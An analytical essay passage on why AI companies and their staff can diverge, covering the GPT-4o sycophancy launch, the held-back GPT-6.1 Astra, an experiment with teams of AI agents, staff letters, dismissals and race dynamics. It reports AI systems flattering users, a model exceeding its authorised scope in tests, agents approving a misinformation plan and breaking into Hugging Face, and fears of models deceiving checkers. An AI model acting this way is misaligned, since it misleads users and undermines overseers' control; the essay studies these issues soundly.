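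The automated tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the update. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk for a while. The company considered holding the update back on the testers' impressions alone, but launched it because of the positive signals from users. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

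Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, concluded that the biggest mistake was to put the automated tests and A/B results ahead of the experts' judgement. OpenAI's account supports this reading. The experts' doubts reached the people making the decision, but those doubts had to outweigh favourable numbers, and an impression that something is off rarely does.

The favourable results were also less independent than they looked, because the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B tests measured the same kind of ratings. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will learn to flatter, and the flattery will then raise its score on a test based on those ratings. The experts were using a different standard, so their doubts deserved more weight than another favourable result based on user ratings.

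OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. A team that checked only its own change could therefore have been right to approve it. As in the medication example, only someone who judged the whole product could have seen the fault.

A rule that discounts impressions can be reasonable. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious behavioural flaw, and testers report that something feels off before 80 per cent of flawed updates and 20 per cent of sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they would raise doubts about 40 of the 50 flawed ones and 190 of the 950 sound ones. A doubt would raise the chance of a flaw from 5 per cent to about 17 per cent. A company that cancelled every update that testers doubted would lose almost five sound ones for each flawed one it stopped. Under these assumptions, a short delay to find out what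 the testers had noticed would usually be better.

The release does not clearly count as divergence. OpenAI mentions only some testers, doesn't report what most of its staff thought, and doesn't say who made the final decision. Thinking that a model seems slightly off is also a weaker objection than thinking it shouldn't be released. The case still shows how a rule about evidence can keep a correct doubt from changing the decision. If most of the staff had shared the doubt but couldn't measure it, the same rule could have produced divergence.

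### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

In 2026 OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company has confirmed this, saying that it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, wrote that OpenAI had planned a public release in October, but that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Reuters was relaying a report in The Wall Street Journal, so the planned date and the test results rest on the Journal's sources.

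By then OpenAI had changed some of its rules for handling uncertainty. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it expanded its existing monitoring of its most capable models and set out what staff should do when the system raises an alarm about a critical security boundary. OpenAI says the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. This default is the opposite of the one in the GPT-4o review, where uncertainty had counted in favour of launching.

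That rule governs when staff pause an activity that has raised an alarm. Releasing a model is a separate decision, so the rule alone does not explain why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's executives also had reason for caution because they had just dealt with a public security incident, and because a model that exceeds its authority while using tools can do more immediate damage than one that flatters people. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had already paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, and was keeping its largest planned run on hold.

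The two cases therefore can't show how much of the difference was due to the rules. There is also no public evidence of what most OpenAI staff thought about holding the model back. They may have agreed with it or wanted to launch, and if they wanted to launch, the company would have been more cautious than its members.

### Organisations made of AI agents

Researchers can't easily test whether an organisation changes its members' choices, because they can't give the same people the same task both individually and as a company. They can do this with AI agents. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams made up of copies of the same model. Most of the lead researchers were at Anthropic, and the main tests used its model Claude Opus 4.1.

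Some teams acted as a consultancy in which managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails and wrote a business proposal for a client. The researchers based ten scenarios on enforcement actions by US federal agencies, so each offered a profitable but harmful course that a real company had allegedly taken. Another AI model graded the proposals for business value and for ethics, judging ethics by how well they fitted the rules of conduct that Anthropic publishes for its models.

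In other teams, a project manager divided software work among coding agents, who had to approve one another's code. In one task they built a system to recommend news articles, using data in which false stories attracted more views. In the other they built one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. For these teams, the ethics score depended on the share of false articles or missed sepsis cases.

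On average, the teams scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics. In a blog post about the experiment, Shen and colleagues describe a scenario in which a bank wants to earn more from consumer loans. The single agent declined to target the most profitable customers because it identified this as predatory lending, and proposed a financial health programme instead. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically. It scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

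Single agents also refused tasks more often, and refusals received a perfect ethics score. However, excluding refusals reduced the single agents' advantage by only about a fifth, from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original scale from 1 to 7. Human raters who judged 74 of the consultancy proposals also gave single agents higher ethics scores, averaging 0.72 compared with 0.38 for teams.

Records of the agents' work suggest two causes. Managers divided tasks into parts, and agents with narrow parts, such as financial projections, tended not to consider ethics. Other agents raised concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped including these agents. On the news task, one agent wrote a plan that maximised misinformation and sent it to another for approval. The second agent had built a more balanced system, but it approved the plan without mentioning the conflict.

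Shen and colleagues then repeated the tests with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. They estimated the gap between teams and single agents for the older model (β₁) and how much the newer model changed it (β₃), so the gap for the newer model is β₁ + β₃. A negative gap in the table means that teams scored lower than single agents. For ethics in the consultancy, the newer model's gap is −0.483 + 0.438 = −0.045.

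| Task | Ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 | Business gap, Opus 4.1 | Business gap, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

The gap nearly disappeared in the consultancy and the sepsis task. On the news task, single agents and teams both improved their ethics scores by about 0.21, so the gap stayed the same. The researchers found no general gap for two OpenAI models. Varying the consultancy's structure, size and roles across 90 versions made little difference to the results, so the character of the members seems to have mattered more than how they were organised.

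Dividing the work can also make a team more reliable. Waites's *Artificial organisations* describes a team in which one agent drafts a document, another checks it against the sources, and a third judges the argument without seeing the sources. Over 474 tasks, the checking agent detected invented material in 52 per cent of drafts. Waites had no controlled comparison, so the figures do not show that the team did better than a single agent would have. But this team had an agent whose whole job was to catch false claims, while many agents in the consultancy had jobs that left ethics out.

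The results only partly apply to human companies. Shen and colleagues see a resemblance to companies in which information barriers and conflicting incentives thwart well-meaning people, but they leave a proper comparison to future work. An AI agent in a narrow role may know little beyond its instructions and messages, while a human bank analyst usually knows what the bank's loans are for. Human staff can also resign or go to the press. But they have salaries and careers to protect, which could make them more willing to keep to their role.

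The single agent's answer is also only a rough substitute for what the members of a team would say privately. A closer test of whether a team's choice differs from its members' views would be to show every agent the finished proposal and ask whether the team should send it. The experiment supports the more limited claim that dividing a task among members can change the outcome, even when the members are identical and nobody sets out to overrule them. It does not show how often this happens in human firms.

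### Whether people can simply change the rules

One objection is that people wrote the rules and can change them. If Dana's form leaves out the most important question, someone chose that form and someone could replace it, so blaming the structure overlooks the people who keep it. Fourie reports a related objection to French from the philosopher Manuel Velasquez, who argued that actions always originate in a corporation's members and that the corporation only carries out and shapes their intentions.

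The objection has some force at OpenAI. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, but the chief executive or their designate makes the final decision. That person could propose giving the group a veto and then approve the change. The company can also commit to new decision rules quickly. A week after it finished releasing the GPT-4o update, it promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.

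But changing a rule takes time and money, and the people who see the need often lack the authority to make the change. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy before the update, and some were researching related problems, but that work was not yet part of the release process. To add a test, someone would have had to design it, get agreement on a passing score and accept delays to later launches to prevent a harm that users had not yet noticed.

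OpenAI reported that the security standards it introduced in 2026 had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring a model added roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run it. In mid-August, weeks after the break-in, much of the work on Astra had yet to move to more secure systems.

These difficulties explain how a rule can survive even though most people who work under it dislike it. They are a much weaker excuse for an executive who knows about the fault and can correct it. When Dana has to sign on Wednesday, she may have no better option than to follow the procedure or refuse. If the company is still using the same form a year later, after users have stopped taking their medication, someone senior has probably decided that changing it isn't worth the trouble.

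### Answering dissent and judging the whole

One remedy is to let any reviewer record an objection to anything about the model, even outside the reviewer's role, and require the decision-maker to answer it in writing before the release. The answer would have to address the alleged defect, much as Resnick's test for rough consensus requires, and the board would receive both the objection and the answer. In the invented company, the testing lead could report the advice about medication, and Dana could no longer sign merely because the reviews were complete.

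Under this remedy, OpenAI would have had to explain why its measurements resolved the testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update, which would have been difficult because none of its release tests tracked sycophancy. The decision-maker could still have launched the update, so the remedy is less restrictive than giving every tester a veto.

OpenAI already documents the advisory group's reasoning and its own justification for accepting risks, and it could attach objections and answers to these records. But the Preparedness Framework does not require the chief executive to answer a member of the group who disagrees.

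Written answers can become a formality. In the AI teams, reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the work, and Shen and colleagues found that simply adding review did not close the ethics gap. Someone outside the chain of approval should therefore read a sample of the objections and answers. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would evaluate its models and safeguards from within the company. Its protocols cover how these organisations hold discussions with employees and resolve disputes, so the organisations might be suited to this task.

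The other remedy is to name one person who must answer the overall question of whether to release the model, and sign the answer. This person would read the objections and could not rely on a list of completed reviews. OpenAI's framework gives the decision to the chief executive or a designate when the risks are severe. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI also promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour at each launch. That approval would help less if it became one more item on a list and nobody considered it together with the other items.

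A named judge can still be wrong, and no one can read every test result for a large model. Naming a judge also gives that person more power to act against everyone else. It would be sensible to choose someone whose pay does not depend on the launch date, and to let the board see any objection the judge rejects.

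## When members stay silent or misjudge what colleagues think

Letting reviewers object to anything helps only if they are willing to speak up. In the invented case at the start, the three panel members might all have kept quiet because each thought the other two supported the release.

### Misreading colleagues, keeping quiet and saying the opposite

Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately reject something but wrongly believe that most of the others accept it. The mistake is easy to make because silence is ambiguous. A reviewer who keeps quiet about her doubts at a meeting knows she is being cautious, but when her colleagues keep quiet too, she may conclude that they have no doubts.

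Suppose all ten people at a meeting oppose a release, but each has only a one in five chance of saying so. About one in ten such meetings will pass without an objection (0.8¹⁰ = 0.107). Someone who expects opponents to speak up four times out of five would take that silence as near proof that nobody else objected.

In his 1974 article *The Abilene Paradox*, the management scholar Jerry Harvey described how a group can do something none of its members want. On a hot afternoon in Coleman, Texas, a family of four is playing dominoes when the father-in-law suggests driving 50 miles to Abilene for dinner. The wife says it sounds like a great idea. Her husband would rather stay, but he agrees because he thinks he is the only one. The mother-in-law agrees too. They return four hours later, exhausted after a bad meal, and discover that none of them wanted to go. The father-in-law had suggested the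 trip only because he thought the others might be bored.

The economist Timur Kuran studied a related behaviour he called preference falsification, in which people misstate what they want because they would lose something by being honest. People can do this even when they know what others think. An engineer may know that her whole team thinks a launch is reckless and still tell the vice-president that she supports it, because he decides promotions.

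| | Do members misjudge their colleagues? | What members do | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralistic ignorance | Yes | Often keep quiet or conform, but the group may have nothing to decide | Learning what the others think |
| Abilene paradox | Yes | Fail to voice their doubts, so the group acts on an agreement that does not exist | Asking everyone before the decision |
| Preference falsification | Not necessarily | Publicly support what they privately reject | Making honesty less costly |

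The family in Harvey's story misjudged one another, held back their doubts and claimed an enthusiasm they did not feel. In a company, the difference between misjudging colleagues and staying silent matters more. Telling the engineer that her colleagues agree with her would change little, because she already knows. In both cases the members still reject the decision, unlike people caught up in groupthink, who talk themselves into believing in it.

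Vincent Bagire (2010) described a possible real example at Makerere University Business School in Uganda. The staff association voted to support legal action against the Ministry of Education, and each member was to contribute to the costs. Bagire interviewed 68 employees, and most said they had never considered the lawsuit a solution but thought others strongly supported it. Interviews after the event are weak evidence because people who have had to pay for a decision have a reason to say they never liked it.

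### How one person can determine whether a hundred speak

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) showed that the number of people who speak up can be a poor guide to the number who object. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, but the model also fits objections to a release.

Suppose all 100 employees of a company think a planned release is wrong, but each will say so only after a certain number of colleagues have. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one employee at each. The employee with threshold 0 speaks first, which prompts the employee with threshold 1, then the employee with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

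Suppose a second company is identical except that the employee with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The employee with threshold 0 speaks, but nobody follows because everyone else will speak only after at least two others have. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51, and all 100 employees oppose the release in both companies. An executive who judged opinion by the number of complaints would see widespread opposition in the first company and only one objector in the second.

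How many people speak depends on where the gap falls. If the threshold of 50 were raised to 51, the process would stop after 50 people had spoken, enough for executives to notice. The people who speak early therefore have disproportionate influence. If the first company dismissed the employee with threshold 0 before the meeting, none of the other 99 would speak.

A small change can also end the silence. If an outsider criticised the second company's release, employees would hear two critics. Both people with threshold 2 would then speak, and everyone else would eventually follow.

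The model shows what could happen but can't predict what a particular company's staff will do, because nobody can observe thresholds in advance and almost any outcome can be explained by choosing suitable thresholds afterwards. Employees also hear mostly from their own team, and many care more about who has spoken than about how many have.

### Evidence that people misread one another

Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller (1993) asked 132 Princeton University students how comfortable they were with students' drinking habits there, and how comfortable they thought the average student was. On an 11-point scale, the students rated their own comfort at about 5.3 on average and the average student's at about 7.0. If the sample was typical, they overestimated how comfortable their fellow students were with the drinking.

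The gap could partly reflect how people answer surveys, since students who wanted to seem responsible might have understated their own comfort. But Prentice and Miller also followed a group of students over a term and found that the men's own attitudes moved towards the norm they had wrongly imagined, while the women's did not. If the same happened in a company, a false belief that everyone supports a risky policy could gradually become true, and the company would no longer be pursuing something its members reject.

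In a setting closer to safety decisions, James Westphal and Michael Bednar (2005) surveyed chief executives and outside directors (board members who are not company employees) at medium-sized American companies. When a company was doing badly, directors who worried about its strategy tended to underestimate how many fellow directors shared the worry. Directors who made this mistake were less likely to raise their concerns at meetings, and their companies were more likely to keep the strategy. Because this was a survey rather than an experiment, other differences between the boards may explain part of the pattern.

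Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) tested whether correcting such a mistake changes what people do. They brought 500 young married men in Riyadh together in groups from the same neighbourhood and asked them privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. About 87 per cent said yes, but most underestimated how many others in the room had agreed. The researchers then told half of the men, chosen at random, the true figure for their group.

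Afterwards, each man could take a gift card or sign his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had seen the figure, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of those who had not. Three to five months later, 16 per cent of the wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent in the other group. The difference in employment was small and could have been due to chance.

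Other attempts to correct people's mistaken beliefs about their peers have failed. In a randomised trial on 18 American campuses, published in 2006, William DeJong and colleagues tested campaigns that told students how much their peers really drank. Students drank less on the campuses with a campaign than on the others. The researchers repeated the trial on 14 other campuses and found no effect, which they reported in 2009. Students may have doubted the campaign's figures, whereas the men in Riyadh had just seen their neighbours fill in the same survey.

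Even the successful experiment involved a private choice with a modest social risk. An employee who objects to a chief executive's plan may risk their career. Learning that 87 per cent of colleagues agree with them might reduce that risk, because a company can't easily dismiss so many of its staff, but would not remove it.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier AI developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces the full text. The signers say that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control AI systems. They argue that society may need more time, but that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They ask the US government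 to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The letter had 1,134 signers at launch. A copy of the list saved that day by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier* shows 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. It lists 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total reached 1,224 a day later and, according to Willison, 1,324 by early August. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni reported 394 signers from OpenAI in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

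Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the letter asks for the means to pause or slow down later, and does not ask anyone to do so now. Some reports made the request sound stronger than it was. In *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold wrote for CNN that the signers had urged the government to slow the pace of development.

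Signers' comments on the list show how much they disagreed on other points. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Dylan Moore, also at OpenAI, did not want the United States to slow down while its competitors kept advancing. We therefore can't tell from the number of signatures how many staff would have supported a pause in July.

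The letter also can't show what most employees thought. thezvi quotes an estimate by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signers at each company by its employee count on LinkedIn and got 9.8 per cent for Anthropic, 3.3 per cent for OpenAI and 1.9 per cent for Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. Using his figure for OpenAI's workforce, the later count of 394 signers would be about 3.8 per cent. The other 96 per cent of OpenAI's employees may have disagreed, feared the consequences, disliked open letters or never seen this one.

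Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. No company had made a decision that the signers rejected, so the letter is not evidence of divergence between staff and their employers.

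The statement may still have corrected mistaken beliefs. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted AI laboratories to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

A group has common knowledge of something if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose a company privately emailed each employee a survey result showing that most staff wanted tools for slowing down. Everyone would know the result, but nobody could be sure that their colleagues had read it too. A public letter with a thousand signers largely removes that doubt. It also avoids Granovetter's problem, because someone who needs to see 500 others sign can see all their names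 on the same day.

This common knowledge is limited to the letter's wording. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination would become possible once people in China, the United States and the laboratories could see that all the others also wanted to slow down. But signers who had agreed only that the tools should exist had not told one another that they wanted to slow down.

Almost a quarter of the signers at launch were anonymous. Some probably thought it was risky to put their names even to a mild letter, but others may have just wanted privacy or signed before they knew their employer would endorse it.

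### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times, republishing a New York Times report, quotes messages that Anthropic employees then sent in a group chat. One wrote, "It's what we've all been saying." Another wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public" and called it a good thing.

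If those messages are accurate, the people in that chat already knew that they agreed, so pluralistic ignorance does not explain why they had kept quiet in public. Fear of how others would react is a better explanation. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns for AI regulation, told the newspaper that people had avoided speaking too publicly because they were scared of seeming alarmist or extreme.

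The chat may have misled its members in the opposite direction, by making them overestimate how many colleagues agreed with them. People who worry about AI are more likely to join a group that discusses the danger, so "we" in the message may have meant a small part of the company.

After Coxon's post, other researchers spoke more bluntly. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Julie Steele of OpenAI said companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind said he was worried that AI would kill everyone. Six people told the newspaper that AI workers were urging top executives to pause development.

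Coxon, Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch had all signed the July letter under their own names, so they already had low thresholds for speaking. Their statements are therefore little evidence of whether more cautious colleagues had started to speak. The sequence looks like Granovetter's chain, with one resignation making it easier for others to speak, but all four had also seen the news about AI agents breaking into Hugging Face, which could have prompted each of them separately.

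In November, Axios reported more doubts among staff at Anthropic and OpenAI about the companies' unreleased models. According to CoinGape's summary, *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models*, the report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at the two companies. Some researchers wanted to limit access to these models, and others wanted to stop further training. Inc. Russia's summary adds that some expected technical solutions to keep new models under control, while others feared that the models could deceive the people checking them.

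A dozen employees who spoke to one newspaper, two dozen sources who spoke to another and the people who chose to sign a letter are not representative samples of staff. To find out what most staff think, someone would have to anonymously survey a random sample at each company about a particular decision. The survey should also ask respondents to guess how their colleagues would answer, since the difference between the guesses and the real answers would measure pluralistic ignorance directly.

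### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks and had investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. Balesni was working on commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning readable so that people could monitor it. Wang had helped lead work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe, and had coined the term "pacing".

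*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, describes the events that led to the dismissals. On 1 September, the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. While looking for the source of the leak, OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. It found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, and had helped METR with its investigation. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

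OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information. In a 9 October statement, which Financial Express quotes at length, its research leaders said the investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described. They said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that it was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. OpenAI also told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once and that the problem extended beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

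The three researchers deny leaking confidential information. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him verbally it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with it, without saying what he had done wrong. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared a proposal on readable reasoning with Greenblatt, but says he had permission to discuss it with him and had removed company secrets. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

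Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not remove it when she asked. She says she later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

These accounts can't all be complete, and the public evidence is not enough to tell which is right. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI alleged a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details. The company says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is normal but leaves outsiders unable to check its claim. The three had criticised OpenAI, but that does not prove it dismissed them for doing so. Companies have legitimate secrets, and an employee can raise valid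 safety concerns and also break a confidentiality rule.

If other staff know exactly which rule the three broke, they can follow it and still object to decisions. Otherwise, they may avoid anything similar, including legitimate conversations with outside evaluators. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with safety organisations, which would help whichever account is true.

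Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute, so his account needs independent support. Axios reported in November that some staff had doubts, which suggests that people were still discussing safety. But those staff spoke to the press anonymously, and some of them worked at Anthropic.

On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the dismissals. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that they asked him to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November and to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. The letter also cites a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives about inadequate monitoring months before the break-in at Hugging Face. The executives reportedly replied that tests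 had to move quickly so that models could ship on time. If so, the executives decided to carry on despite the employees' warning, and silence was not the problem.

### What contracts and the law allow staff to say

Arguments about what OpenAI's staff may say go back at least to April 2024, when the company dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with outside researchers. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, summarises his side, including his claim that OpenAI had reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about poor security.

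In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company released most former employees from the agreements. These terms could silence even people who no longer had a job to lose. They also forbade people to mention the agreement, so outsiders could wrongly assume that former employees who said nothing had no complaints.

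Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published a letter asking for protection from retaliation. They said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, as South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported. Five US senators also asked Altman about the agreements, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Following whistleblower disclosure senators demand answers from OpenAI*.

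California has since addressed part of the problem with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report either a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to deal with the reported problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the person who used it what they are doing about the report.

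The act has gaps that could keep employees silent. It covers only those who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most of a company's staff. It also does not list outside non-profits among the recipients of a protected report. Korbak and Balesni probably had jobs that the act covers, but it would not clearly protect a conversation with METR or Greenblatt. And a researcher who thinks the company is moving too fast may have no specific danger or violation to report.

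### Secret polls and protected channels

If employees misjudge what their colleagues think, the company can run a short secret poll before it makes a decision. Employees could say whether the company should release the model and estimate what share of their colleagues will say no. Publishing both results to everyone who took part would make them common knowledge within the group. The Riyadh experiment offers some support for this, since it worked by showing people their own group's combined private answers. The failed campus trial is a reason to let staff check how the company collected the answers.

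A poll doesn't protect the people who answer it if the result reveals how they voted. If all three members of a safety panel vote no and the company publishes the count, everyone knows how each of them voted. Polling a larger group helps, and randomised response can protect people further. Before answering "Do you oppose the release?", each person secretly tosses a coin. They say yes if it lands heads, whatever they think, and otherwise answer truthfully. A manager who sees a yes can't tell whether it reflects the person's opinion or the coin toss.

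The company can still estimate how many employees oppose the release. If 80 out of 100 oppose it, all 80 will say yes, and so will about half of the other 20, giving around 90 yes answers. The estimated share of opponents is twice the share of yes answers minus one, or 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. The coin tosses add some error, but the estimate will usually fall within about nine percentage points of the truth. With only three people, the error would be far too large for the estimate to be useful.

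Polls can also make objectors quieter. If only 15 per cent of staff oppose a release, publishing the figure will show them how isolated they are, even if they know the model best. Reviewers should therefore keep the right to have their objections answered even when a developer polls its staff.

Employees who have evidence of a danger need a way to report it as well as a vote. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) analysed records from a provider of internal reporting systems to American companies and found that firms whose staff used these systems more had fewer lawsuits and paid less in government fines. This is encouraging but does not prove that the systems prevented lawsuits and fines, because well-run firms may both receive more reports and break fewer laws.

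A channel for raising concerns has to protect the people who use it from anyone who might punish them, and OpenAI's new arrangement with outside assessors only partly does this. In November 2026, OpenAI chose four organisations, including Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI said that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

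Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes another term, which lets Apollo disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. These conditions guard against rumours and protect trade secrets, but an employee who fears retaliation is unlikely to use a channel that alerts the employer at the start. OpenAI could let any employee speak to the assessors in confidence and check the assessors' reports for secrets before publication.

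## When competition pushes firms towards an outcome none of them prefers

Suppose every employee of an AI developer could object in confidence, and the executives always did what most of the staff wanted. The company could still contribute to an outcome that nobody there wants, because the outcome also depends on what its rivals do.

### Two games between two developers

In this example, two companies each choose whether to race to build a more powerful model or to slow down and work on safety. The table gives one company's payoffs in points, and the rival's follow the same pattern. The two games differ only in the payoff from racing while the rival slows.

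| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies slow | 6 | 6 |
| The company races and its rival slows | 8 | 5 |
| The company slows and its rival races | 2 | 2 |
| Both companies race | 4 | 4 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company gets 2 points more by racing, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore race and get 4 points each, although they would have got 6 each by slowing. Proof that the rival is slowing doesn't help, because the company can then get 8 by racing. Someone has to change the payoffs. For example, a regulator could fine each company more than 2 points for racing, which would make slowing the better choice for both.

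In the assurance game, each company does best by matching its rival, whether the rival slows or races. A company that thinks its rival will slow with probability p can expect 2 + 4p points from slowing and 4 + p from racing, so it should slow if p is above two thirds. Fines are unnecessary, but each company needs good evidence that the other will slow. A promise is not enough, because a company that planned to race would still gain from persuading its rival to slow (5 points instead of 4). An outside evaluator with access to both companies could supply better evidence.

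The games differ less if the companies play repeatedly. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a company that races while its rival slows gains 2 points once. If the rival then races in every later round, the company loses 2 points each time. Slowing is therefore the better choice if each round is more likely than not to be followed by another and each company can see what the other did. The threat of retaliation then deters racing, as the regulator's fine would, but it fails if winning one round would decide the contest permanently.

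A danger to both companies can turn the first game into the second. Suppose that whenever either company races, each loses L points from the risk of a disaster. Racing against a rival that slows then gives 8 − L points, so slowing is better if L is more than 2. A company unsure about its rival should slow if p, the chance that the rival slows, is above 2/L, which is two thirds when L is 3 and one fifth when L is 10. But a company certain that its rival will race loses L points whatever it does, so the size of L doesn't affect its choice.

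### Rejecting the race but not the company's choice

Suppose everyone at both companies accepts the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. Every employee would rather see both companies slow than both race, but would advise their own company to race, because slowing alone would bring it 2 points instead of 4. Both companies race, and neither has acted against its members. The members all reject the joint outcome, but this is not divergence, because no organisation chose that outcome. The industry has no board or vote that could have chosen it.

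Some public statements by staff fit this description. Axios reported that Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed the staff letter of July 2026, wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Someone who believes that can still think OpenAI is right to keep going until other developers agree to slow down.

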